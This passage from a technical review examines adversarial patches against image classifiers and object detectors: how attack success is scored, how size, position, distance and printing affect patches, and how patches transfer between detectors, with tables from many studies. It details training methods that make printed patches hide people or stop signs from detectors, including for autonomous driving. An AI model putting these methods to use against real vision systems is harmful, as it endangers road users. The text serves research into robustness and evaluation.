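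The differences on RT-DETRv2 and YOLO11 are small enough to be chance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and the success rate varied by up to 3.75%. In the same paper, the average success rate rose from 72.1% to 73.5% when they varied the patch's position within each batch of training pictures instead of only between batches, but five runs of each kind are weak evidence of an improvement. Most papers on patches don't report how much results vary between training runs, so readers can't tell whether a lead of two or three points is due to chance. Bayer and colleagues fixed the seed for placing patches in the test pictures, which makes comparisons between patches fairer but doesn't show how much a patch would change if they trained it again.

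PASR counts a person as hidden only if no box overlaps them, but one hidden person is enough for the whole picture to count as a success. The one-person rule is why random patches scored between 16% and 23%, which on seven of eight detectors was higher than their ordinary success rate. In a crowd, PASR can also understate success, because a box around a neighbour may overlap the hidden person and make the attack count as a failure. Even a box that touches a pedestrian's outline by a few pixels counts as a detection, though it won't necessarily make a car brake.

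For a moving car, how long a detection failure lasts may be more informative. Cao and colleagues filmed a standing person with a printed patch from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The longest stretch without detection was 2.3 seconds with their patch and 0.2 to 0.4 seconds with three earlier patches. They report only one figure per patch, so another drive might have given different results.

### Scoring a defence

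Measurements of defences can mislead in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on their benchmark of 94,000 images, which contain 94 types of patch. Many of these defences try to locate and remove the patch, so some earlier papers had scored defences by how accurately they located patches.

The defence NAPGuard was clearly the best at locating patches, but the attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A defence can also mark the patch correctly and still damage the picture. PAD, for example, sometimes mistook people for patches, which led the detector to make wrong predictions.

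The location score also depends on how one averages it across images. Suppose a defence's mask and a large patch together cover 1,000 pixels and overlap on 900 of them, while in a second image the mask and a small patch cover 100 pixels and overlap on 10. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 83%, while averaging the two images' IoUs gives 50%.

Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object (here, the person) because it agrees with how well the defence works. That agreement is almost true by definition, since both numbers depend on whether the detector finds the person. AP is still the right measure, because a defence is meant to restore the detection. However, it brings back the problem of fragmented boxes, so it helps that they also report the success rate.

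Their results also show that defences with similar mean AP can differ widely in the worst case. Without a defence, the mean AP was 30.7%. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard raised it to 76.5%, 76.1% and 75.9%. In the worst case for each defence, AP was 55.8% for NutNet, 46.9% for NAPGuard and 41.0% for PAD. The worst case matters more than the mean because an attacker can choose the patch that works best. Even the worst-case figure overstates the protection if the attacker knows the defence and trains against it.

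### The minimum to look for

A reported success rate for a hiding attack is hard to interpret without:

- the result with no patch, and with a control patch of the same size in the same place;
- the confidence cut-off and the IoU minimum;
- the source of the correct answers, human labels or the detector itself;
- the unit (person, picture, frame or video) and the number of separate scenes;
- the share of successes in which the detector returned no box at all;
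- the spread over several training runs.

Thys and colleagues' 2019 experiment does fairly well by this standard. They used a control patch, explained their cut-off and disclosed the source of the correct answers. They didn't separate missing boxes from misplaced ones. They also didn't report repeated training runs, but the 61-point gap between their best patch and the control is far too large to be explained by a different random seed.

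## How much do size, position and distance matter?

The classifier patches in earlier tests covered from 2% of the picture (LaVAN) to about 10% (Brown's patch), largely because their tasks differed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues kept the task the same and trained remote patches against YOLOv3 in seven sizes, from 20 by 20 to 140 by 140 pixels, for pictures of 416 by 416 pixels. Their white-square control helps separate the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering more of the scene.

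No patch smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, or 2.1% of the picture, had a success rate above 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8%, the rate passed 90%, and larger patches raised it only slightly. These thresholds are rough because the test used only eight pictures, so one picture could move the average by up to 12.5 points. The 90% rate also holds only under what Pavlitskaya and colleagues call ideal conditions, apparently with the patch always in the same spot.

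### Why DPatch worked at any size

Liu and colleagues found that patch size had almost no effect. Their "cow" patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.38 at 20 by 20 pixels, 0.36 at 40 by 40 and 0.29 at 80 by 80, although the largest patch has 16 times the area of the smallest.

This is probably because they never clipped the colours. In a weighted sum of pixel values, a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it has and how extreme their values are. Valid colour values soon reach their limits, and then only more pixels can strengthen the patch. Without limits, 400 pixels with values 16 times as large can contribute as much as 6,400 ordinary ones.

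The test also left little room for a difference to appear. "Cow" was the most effective of the four target classes compared, and the AP for cows alone accounts for 0.23 of the remaining 0.38 points of mAP. A "bike" patch, which still left an mAP of about 25, would have shown the effect of size more clearly.

Size clearly matters for patches in printable colours. When Schack and colleagues enlarged a printed remote patch from 12% to 30% of the picture, it suppressed many more detections. Digital tests showed the same trend, with a stronger effect. For a patch that overlaps its object, the size needed also depends on the object. The smallest printed square that clearly lowered YOLOv5's confidence was 11 cm wide for a tennis racket and 7 cm for the other objects in the scene.

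A patch's success rate can rise in jumps as the patch gets larger. *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch that takes effect only when the camera's picture blurs. Against a classifier, its success rate rose steadily with size and came close to 100% at 64 by 64 pixels. When the patch was meant to make YOLOv5 detect a stop sign that wasn't there, the rate jumped at 32 pixels and again at 64. *TPatch* attributes these jumps to the detector's three grids for objects of different sizes.

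### A shift of one pixel

Pavlitskaya and colleagues next trained a 100-by-100-pixel patch that was always in the centre of the picture. Its success rate there was 95%, but shifting it by one pixel cut this to about 18%. Karmon and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to position in classifier patches made for one picture and one position.

This is surprising at first, because a convolutional network slides the same filters over the whole picture. The probable cause is that some layers also shrink the picture. Suppose a patch has alternating white and black columns, and a layer reads only every second column. It gets either all the white columns or all the black ones, and moving the patch by one pixel switches between them. YOLOv3's coarsest grid has one cell for every 32 pixels, so a patch trained at one position can come to depend on its exact alignment with the grid. Pavlitskaya and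 colleagues didn't test this explanation. (Vision transformers raise a similar question, because they cut the picture into fixed squares.)

Random placement during training raised the success rate at random positions to 72.1%. Varying the position within each batch as well gave 73.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. A more gradual method, in which the patch starts at the centre and moves within a window that grows during training, gave 68% to 69%. It took about 36 hours, as did random placement, compared with 31 hours for the fixed position.

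### Does location matter or not?

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who concluded that a DPatch's location doesn't influence the attack. They compared two 20-by-20-pixel "bike" patches on Faster R-CNN. The patch fixed in the corner reduced mAP to 25.14 (25.41 when calculated from the class values in the same table), and the one placed at random locations reduced it to 25.51.

Each patch was thus tested where it had been trained to work. Liu and colleagues don't report moving the corner patch, whereas the patch against YOLOv3 failed when it was shifted by one pixel. The two findings are compatible, because an attacker can train a patch for one place or for many, but can't count on a patch trained for one place to work in another.

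The two studies still disagree about how much random placement weakens a patch. The attack lost more than 20 points in Pavlitskaya and colleagues' tests but almost nothing in Liu and colleagues' tests of DPatch. DPatch's unclipped colours may explain this difference too, because a patch with unlimited pixel values can be strong enough to work even in a poor position. The DPatch results for fixed and random placement are also oddly close. AP differs by at most one point in each of the 20 classes, which is less than one would expect from two separately trained patches.

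An attacker with a ready-made patch can choose a good position for it in each new picture. Kimhi and colleagues do this without further training by placing the patch where a segmentation model, which assigns pixels to objects, is most confident. Some earlier attacks kept the patch on the background.

### What robustness costs

Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches that they had trained only for varied positions, but these did not lower any object's confidence below the 0.5 threshold for detection. The researchers therefore added random changes of hue, brightness, saturation and contrast to the training, along with rotations of up to 15 degrees and patch sizes between 60 and 120 pixels.

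| What varied in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, tested in the same place | 95% |
| Position | 72.1% |
| Position, also within each batch | 73.5% |
| Position, size, rotation, colour and lighting | 56.1% |

With the growing window instead of random placement, the last figure was only 35.8%. Both figures are averages over five training runs on COCO pictures, so they appear to come from digital tests, although the paper lists them with its real-world experiments. Part of the final drop probably comes from a harder test, because if the test patches also varied between 60 and 120 pixels, most of them were smaller than the 100-pixel patches in the other rows.

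Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, distinguished peak success from average success more clearly. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with simulated patches for 15 target classes, sorted into easy, medium and hard. They then rotated each patch through a full circle in its own plane and averaged its success over all angles.

| Target classes | Trained upright only | Trained at all angles |
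|---|---|---|
| Five easy | 8% | 81% |
| Five medium | 6% | 49% |
| Five hard | 1% | 2% |

When patches for easy and medium targets were trained only upright, they succeeded almost every time upright but failed as soon as they were rotated. After training at all angles, the patches for medium targets succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, so they worked over a wider range but less reliably when upright. The success rate for easy targets fell much less.

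Training can't make a patch work from every angle. When Lennon and colleagues turned the patches away from the camera, success fell steeply at about 60 degrees, where a flat patch looks half as wide, and was almost zero by 70 degrees. Schack and colleagues found that their remote patch on YOLOv3 tolerated only about 40 degrees of turning away from the camera and about 20 degrees of rotation in its own plane.

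Lighting is harder to imitate in training. In the same study, changing the brightness digitally hardly affected the patch, but a printed patch stopped working once strong light overexposed the picture. With the printed patch under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40. In the closest digital imitation of that light, its mAP was 0.14, so the digital test greatly overstated the attack's effect.

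A wider training range can even lower the average. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced Eykholt's stop-sign attack on YOLOv2 and trained it with two ranges of sign sizes. These are the success rates in a driving simulator:

| Distance | Sign 30 to 100 pixels wide | Sign 30 to 416 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 6.7% | 98.6% |
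| 5–10 m | 37.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–15 m | 68.3% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 58.5% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 99.1% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 70.5% | 51.9% |

The wide range did better only at 4 to 5 metres, the shortest distance tested, and ruined the attack at middle distances. The pattern may contribute little to the high success rates at the longest distances, because YOLOv2 also tends to miss unaltered signs from that far away.

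Yuan and Zhang found a similar limit for targeted patches on classifiers. A patch trained without random transformations worked almost only from the view it was made for. Strong transformations considerably widened the range of views from which it worked, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain. Nearly all the benefit came from changes of perspective, position and scale. Training with blur and image noise alone left the success rate close to zero from most views.

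### From pixels to metres

A simple formula relates a patch's size in the picture to its distance from the camera:

s = f · L / D

Here s is the patch's width in pixels, L its real width, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, also in pixels. For example, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) report in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* that the front camera in Waymo's driving dataset takes images 1,920 pixels wide, with a view of 25.2 degrees to each side, so f = 960 / tan 25.2°, or about 2,040 pixels.

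A patch 40 cm wide, like the one by Thys and colleagues, then fills 2,040 × 0.4 / 5 ≈ 163 pixels at 5 metres. But a detector rarely processes the full picture. If it first shrinks the width from 1,920 to 416 pixels, the patch shrinks with it:

| Distance | Width in the camera's picture | Width after resizing | Paper covered by one remaining pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 163 pixels | 35 pixels | 1.1 cm |
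| 20 m | 41 pixels | 9 pixels | 4.5 cm |

At both 5 and 20 metres, resizing removes about 95% of the patch's pixels. At 20 metres, fewer than 80 of roughly 1,670 are left, and each is the average colour of a 4.5 cm square of paper. Stripes or dots much finer than that merge into a uniform colour. A detector with an input 640 pixels wide would keep more of the pattern, because the patch would be about 54 pixels across at 5 metres and 14 at 20.

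Pavlitskaya and colleagues needed a patch 100 pixels wide, which is hard to achieve at a distance. With this camera and a 416-pixel input, a 40 cm patch reaches that width only within about 1.8 metres of the camera. A remote patch would have to be 1.1 metres wide to span 100 pixels at 5 metres, and 4.5 metres wide at 20 metres.

Distance is less of a problem for a patch on a person, because the person shrinks along with it and the patch still covers the same share of the body. But at 20 metres, someone 1.8 metres tall is only about 40 pixels tall after the image is resized. At that size the patch has lost its detail, and the detector may still recognize the person from the overall outline.

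### How far printed patches work

*DOEPatch* (2023) photographed each printed patch 100 times in each of three distance ranges. The patches became less effective at 5 to 7 metres, and all of them failed at 8 to 10 metres. The 60 cm phantom poster in *Seeing isn't Believing*, however, still worked at 25 metres when the camera faced it. A range in metres is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the patch's size, the camera and the detector's input size.

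Angle and distance also interact. Yuan and Zhang photographed targeted patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and ran a vision transformer on the pictures:

| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The 66.9% at a steep angle doesn't fit the rest of the table and may come from a few favourable scenes. In simulated views, larger patches did better overall but still failed when the camera was too far away or too far to the side.

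Distance can also inflate a hiding attack's success rate, because detectors miss small objects anyway. Bagley and colleagues saw detection scores for their cardboard figures fall with distance even when the screen showed no patch. Wang and colleagues found that this effect can be large. They printed the reproduced stop-sign attack and filmed the sign from the roadside at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Averaged over nine distance ranges, YOLOv2 missed the sign 71.2% of the time, which they report as the attack's success rate. By the same calculation, it missed an unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern accounts for less than 5 percentage points.

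Wang and colleagues then changed the sizes used in training, which earlier attacks had drawn with equal probability. A car approaching at a steady speed spends more time far from the sign than close to it, so it records many more frames in which the sign is small. Under the formula above, the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears in twice as many frames while it grows from 20 to 40 pixels as while it grows from 40 to 80.

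The new training followed the 1/s² rule and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time or the detector would rarely find the sign even without an attack. In the remaining range, from 5 to 20 metres for YOLOv2, the miss rate was 32.5% for an unaltered sign, 33.1% with the original pattern and 84.6% with the new one. The original pattern therefore had almost no effect at these distances. In simulation, none of the original attacks made a car run the stop sign at normal speeds, while the new ones did so in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and the speed.

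### Patterns that work at several sizes

A single pattern trained on many sizes has to compromise between them. Another approach is to build several sizes into the pattern itself. The nested poster in *Seeing isn't Believing* did this with a separate centre for short distances. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) develops the idea with a self-similar pattern, whose parts resemble the whole.

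Suppose the 40 cm patch contains a 10 cm copy of itself. With the camera above, the copy is 9 pixels wide at 5 metres, the same width as the whole patch at 20 metres. As the camera approaches, the copy can work in place of the whole patch. The copy also helps when the camera is so close that part of the patch lies outside the frame, which the paper describes as a second weakness of ordinary patches.

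A self-similar patch is difficult to train because the smaller copy is also part of the larger pattern, so any change to one affects the other. The paper introduces two geometric measures to track how these local changes affect the training of the whole patch. It also simulates the blur that comes with distance. The resulting patches had a high success rate on several detectors in digital tests, and the researchers also tried them in simulated and physical scenes with different lighting, movement and angles. Showing that self-similarity itself is responsible would require comparing these patches at each distance with ordinary ones trained on the same sizes and blur.

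### Choosing place, pattern and size together

An attacker who makes a new patch for each picture can also search for the best place and the smallest sufficient size. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* does this within a limited number of queries, or trial inputs. Its patches are not universal, but they show how much size and position matter when the attacker can choose both. The program repeats three steps:

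1. It picks a promising place, judging by how close the place is to an object, how much texture it has and whether it touches the border. Some randomness in the choice makes it try uncertain places too.
2. It tests small random changes to the pattern and moves the pattern towards those that lowered the detector's confidence most.
3. If several rounds bring no improvement, it enlarges the patch.

An attack succeeds if the confidence in the picture's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. The table compares the growing patch with patches of a fixed size, in pictures of the same size as before:

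| Detector | Fixed, 80 pixels (3.7% of the picture) | Fixed, 160 pixels (14.8%) | Growing patch | Median area of the growing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 48.2% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66.2% | 79.6% | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 36.0% | 55.4% | 59.1% | 8.3% |

Starting with a small patch and growing it saved a lot of area without lowering the success rate. But the growing patch used more queries, which may explain part of its lead over the large fixed patch. There was also no plain patch for comparison, so some of the success may come from just covering the object, since the search favours places on or near it.

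Using the features of each location to choose where to place the patch helped less than the paper's conclusion suggests. A version of the attack that ignored these features succeeded about as often on all three detectors, with success rates of 78.9% on YOLOv5 and 89.6% on Faster R-CNN. The features saved many queries only on Faster R-CNN, where the median number of queries was 177 with them and 353 without.

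The query counts are uncertain. For the same attack on YOLOv5, one table gives a median of 1,079 queries and another gives 49. An earlier attack needed about 110,000, and the paper uses the lower figure to claim an advantage of more than a thousandfold. With the higher figure, the advantage is about a hundredfold. The typical drop in confidence listed for Faster R-CNN, 0.075, can't be right if nearly 90% of the attacks lowered confidence by at least 0.25.

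In the physical test, the researchers printed one patch for a bottle and photographed it from only 40 to 54 cm away. With the patch on the original bottle, YOLOv5 detected a chair or a television. On two other bottles, it still detected a bottle, with 41% and 81% confidence, but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

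## Does a patch made for one model work on another?

A patch made for one model usually keeps some of its effect on another, but how much depends on what has changed. The attacked model may have the same architecture as the one the patch was made for but different weights, or it may have a different architecture. The images may come from another dataset, the objects may belong to another class, or the patch may be printed rather than digital. Many published tests change two or three of these at once.

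### Ten patches against 127 classifiers

In the largest test on classifiers, *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) trained ten patches, each aimed at one class, such as "banana", "sock" or "typewriter keyboard". Each patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of the picture. The team trained each one on three networks together, using only 20 pictures, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They then pasted every patch into 5,000 test pictures and ran all 50,000 patched pictures through 127 classifiers. Kimhi and colleagues and Kumar and Agarwal later reused these patches.

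These are the results for seven of them, the first three being the networks used in training:

| Classifier | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch | Target comes top | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (surrogate) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (surrogate) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
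| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Pintor and colleagues list detailed results for 12 classifiers that they had not trained on. On each one, the target class ranked first in at most 10.6% of pictures. The last column shows that the pattern still raised the target's ranking, but usually not to first place. A class picked at random would be in the top ten about 1% of the time, but on GoogLeNet the target was there in nearly half of the pictures.

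These patches are therefore of little use to an attacker who needs an unknown classifier to output one particular label. They are more useful to an attacker who wants any error, though part of the lost accuracy comes from covering the object. On the network with adversarial training, covering may explain most of the loss, since the network hardly ever output the target label. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches, and a classifier's accuracy with these was close to a linear function of its normal accuracy. The relation was looser with the trained patches, so classifiers differ in how well they resist the pattern itself.

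### Between YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Wu and colleagues made the first broad study of transfer between detectors. Their loss for hiding people is

L = E Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

where sᵢ is the raw score of candidate box i, positive if the detector considers that the box contains an object and negative if not. For Faster R-CNN this is the general objectness score, and for YOLO it is the score for "person". Four boxes with scores of 2, 0, −0.5 and −3 add 9, 1, 0.25 and 0 to the loss. A box below −1 adds nothing, so training does not spend the patch's limited pixels on boxes that are already well below the threshold. (This is a squared hinge loss.) To train on several detectors, they add up the same sum for each.

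They used 10,000 COCO pictures of people and attacked YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. One version proposes regions from features at a single scale, and the other uses several scales. The table gives the AP for people:

| Patch trained on | Faster R-CNN, one scale | Faster R-CNN, several scales | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, one scale | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
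| Faster R-CNN, several scales | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2 and multi-scale Faster R-CNN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| None (plain grey) | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

Surprisingly, the YOLOv2 patch reduced the performance of both versions of Faster R-CNN more than the patches trained on those models did. Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches work on Faster R-CNN, but that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO.

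That conclusion holds for the single-scale patch, which lowered the two YOLO models' scores by only 8 to 10 points more than a plain grey patch did. The multi-scale patch lowered both by 25.4 points more than grey. Also relative to grey, the YOLOv2 patch lowered the two Faster R-CNN models' scores by 24.8 and 28.5 points, and the YOLOv3 patch lowered them by 17.6 and 18.5. The difference therefore depends more on the particular surrogate model than on its family.

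Adding a second detector to the training did not always help either. The patch trained on YOLOv2 alone left YOLOv3 with an AP of 18.1, while the one trained on both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN left it with 39.0. A patch has a limited number of pixels, and those that work against Faster R-CNN may do little against YOLOv3.

Wu and colleagues also retrained each detector from scratch, keeping the architecture and changing only the weights. Most patches worked about as well on the retrained copy, but the YOLOv3 patch lost more than half of its effect. It scored 47.8 points below grey on the original YOLOv3 and 21.4 points below grey on the retrained one.

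### Other classes and other datasets

Wu and colleagues trained three patches, one each to hide people, horses and buses, and tested them all on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. The person patch gave a lower AP than a plain grey patch for every class. For horses, the AP was 84.5 without a patch, 22.7 with the grey one and 8.3 with the person patch.

The horse patch left horses at 27.9, hiding them less well than a grey rectangle. It did worse than grey on half of the classes, and the bus patch did worse than grey on seven. The evidence for transfer between classes therefore comes almost entirely from the person patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that this patch works on so many classes because people appear in photographs with most other things. It may also just be the best trained of the three, since COCO contains far more people than horses or buses.

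In the same study, patches seemed to transfer better to other datasets. Patches trained on COCO greatly lowered the AP for people in PASCAL VOC and INRIA pictures, even when the detector was trained on VOC instead of COCO. Patches trained on several detectors did best in these tests.

Liu and colleagues claim the strongest transfer for their DPatch, which is placed in a corner of the image. A patch trained on COCO lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC from 75.10 to 28.00, and that of a YOLO trained on the same data from 65.70 to 24.34. Transfer between architectures was almost complete. A patch trained on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one trained on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's to 0.02.

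We can learn very little about real patches from these numbers, because Liu and colleagues never clipped the colour values. A patch with values far outside the normal range may overwhelm any convolutional network, which would explain why it worked just as well on a different architecture.

### From the screen to paper

Wu and colleagues printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They took 630 pictures, including some without a poster. The YOLOv2 patch again lowered AP the most.

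The patches were much less effective when both the detector and the medium changed. In digital tests, the YOLOv2 patch had reduced the AP of the multi-scale Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. In the poster photographs, this detector was the most robust, and the patches lowered its AP only slightly. FCOS, a detector without preset candidate boxes that none of the patches had been trained on, was the most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because the posters hide the centre of the body, on which FCOS depends. Blank posters did not fool it, though, so the pattern must matter too. But FCOS did well against the same kind of patterns on sweatshirts, so a ranking of detectors by robustness can change with the printed object.

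Transfer also depended on the training images. A patch trained against YOLOv2 on INRIA images instead of COCO had a high success rate on YOLOv2 when printed, but it transferred less well to the other detectors. INRIA is smaller and less varied than COCO, so a patch trained on it is probably more specific to the model it was trained against.

To find out why printed patches do worse than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made what they call paper dolls. They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid small paper patches on the people in them and photographed the result. They had three suspects:

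- the camera, which turns the scene into pixels and compresses the file;
- the artificial edges around a pasted patch, which may help a digital attack;
- differences in colour and texture between a large poster and the digital pattern.

The small prints reproduced the digital patterns very closely, so the third cause should have mattered much less. Yet the paper dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the camera is the main cause. That is plausible, but a paper patch also lacks digital edges, so the test can't separate the first cause from the second.

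### Training a patch to transfer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, treat poor transfer as overfitting. A model that has seen too few examples does well on those and badly on new ones. In learning theory, the gap between the two grows roughly as

√(log c / N)

where N is the number of examples and c measures how complex the trained object can be. When the trained object is a patch, the examples are detectors as well as pictures. An attacker with thousands of pictures but a single detector still has only one example of a detector, and the patch can come to depend on its peculiarities. The formula offers two remedies, more examples or a simpler patch.

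The direct way to get more examples is to train the patch on an ensemble of several detectors at once. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector then scores badly on the others. Suitable detectors are hard to collect and slow to train against, so Huang and colleagues imitate the effect with only one detector.

Huang and colleagues slightly crop, rotate and recolour the training pictures. They also vary the detector itself. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction F(z) to their input z. During training, Huang and colleagues replace the output z + F(z) with z + r · F(z). Half the time r is 1, which leaves the block unchanged, and otherwise r is a random number between 0 and 2. Each step thus attacks a slightly different detector, so training favours patterns that don't need a block to respond in exactly one way. Finally, they usually cover part of the patch with a grey square,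 40% as wide as the patch, so that the patch's effect can't depend on one small area. Cheng and colleagues later used a similar idea in DePatch.

The table shows the effect on patches trained on YOLOv5. The scores are average precision (AP) for people, with the detector's own output on clean pictures as 100.

| Change to the training | YOLOv5 | Average of seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 48.3 |
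| Varied pictures | 18.5 | 42.4 |
| Varied detector | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Partly covered patch | 6.8 | 32.5 |
| All three | 1.4 | 19.6 |

Varying the pictures made the patch weaker on its own detector but stronger on the others, as one would expect from less overfitting. The other two changes made it stronger on its own detector and the others, so they seem to improve the patch in general.

Part of the improvement came from simpler changes. Huang and colleagues also adjusted how the step size shrinks during training and made the patch smaller relative to the person. For patches trained on YOLOv2, these two changes alone lowered the average on the other detectors from 36.5 to 16.6, and the three new techniques lowered it further to 9.2. The two changes therefore account for almost three quarters of the gain. The first row of the table above is supposed to include them, but its two values are identical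 to those listed elsewhere for the original method of Thys and colleagues, so the gains in the other rows may also include the effect of these two changes.

The YOLOv5 patch transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new detector. The patch was made from INRIA pictures, and YOLOv5's AP with the patch rose from 1.4 on INRIA to 37.3 on people in COCO and 38.7 on security-camera footage. Huang and colleagues report no control patch for the last two datasets, so the patch's effect there is unclear.

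### Which surrogate to train on

In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 patches on every detector. Larger models within a family usually produced patches that transferred better, and the patches that transferred best came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models. Patches from the two smallest YOLOv8 models, YOLO-NAS and the transformer RT-DETR transferred poorly. Patches from most other families worked better on YOLO-NAS than its own patches did.

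*T-SEA* also found that patches trained on small models transfer poorly. Those trained on the "tiny" versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 left the other detectors with an average AP of 48 and 42, the two weakest results among the eight surrogates. *CBA* (2023), a study of aerial images, suggests that a YOLOv2 patch transferred badly because training against a poor detector finds only limited information, enough to fool that detector but not a more powerful one.

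This can't be the whole explanation, because YOLOv2 was the best surrogate of the eight in *T-SEA* and arguably the best in the study by Wu and colleagues. An old detector may have few peculiarities for a patch to exploit, so the patch has to rely on features that other detectors share, but none of these studies tested that.

The 2024 study also found that all 28 detectors were unusually sensitive to a patch of medium grey. Bayer and colleagues suspect that detectors may learn to ignore this grey because it often fills the gaps between pictures during training. If so, a grey control patch overstates the effect of covering alone, and subtracting that effect makes an attack look somewhat weaker than it is.

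A different approach is to attack features that many detectors share. Two detectors may build their boxes differently but still recognize a person by similar shapes, especially if both were trained on COCO. Patches that disturb these shared features should transfer better than patches that exploit the final scoring step of one detector design. The hidden-layer loss in *Seeing isn't Believing* follows this idea, and Bayer and colleagues cite a method that trains patches by redistributing a detector's attention maps.

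### Results from 2026

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, claim to suppress such shared features. Their attack is a clothing texture that covers about 85% of the body, trained on flat photographs and on moving 3D figures seen from above. They report these success rates between detectors:

| Trained on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
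| YOLO models | Deformable DETR, a transformer | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |

Patches transfer well between YOLO models but much less well from YOLO to other detectors. The high transfer rates from Deformable DETR to YOLO contrast with the poor transfer that Bayer and colleagues found for RT-DETR. The two detectors are different transformers, and the attacks also differ in size, since a texture over most of the body covers much more area than a square on the chest.

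It is less clear that shared features explain the results. The training objective includes the detector's confidence, a term for keeping that confidence low over consecutive frames, and a smoothness penalty. It doesn't include internal features, so the idea that the texture suppresses them is an interpretation of the results. The texture also didn't transfer to every newer YOLO model. Trained on YOLOv2, it lowered the share of people detected to 63.8% on YOLOv8n and 67.1% on YOLOv10n, but YOLOv12n still detected 92.4%.

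Yan and colleagues tested patches between eight detectors, but their paper describes the results table inconsistently. According to the table's heading, the columns show the detector used for training, but according to the text they show the detector attacked. A YOLOv2 patch on Faster R-CNN in INRIA pictures therefore leaves an AP of either 1.15% or 44.25%. The text's version seems more likely, because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest target for nearly every patch and the old YOLOv2 the easiest. Under either reading, patches exchanged between YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 left an AP of 12.4% in one direction and 25.7% in the other, compared with about 7% for a patch on its own detector.

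The best evidence for ensembles comes from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They trained their attack, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only SSD was unseen among their three test detectors. They also trained it on the other two pairs, so that each detector was left out once, and on all three together. The table gives the mAP on COCO, with the plain white patch as the control because it lowered mAP the most.

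| Detector | White patch | Left out of training | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| SSD | 52.1 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

Leaving a detector out of training reduced the attack's effect by only 1 to 5 points, and the patch still lowered the unseen detector's score by 12 to 26 points more than the white patch did. When the surrogate models are this varied, an attacker seems to need little knowledge of the target, at least in digital tests.

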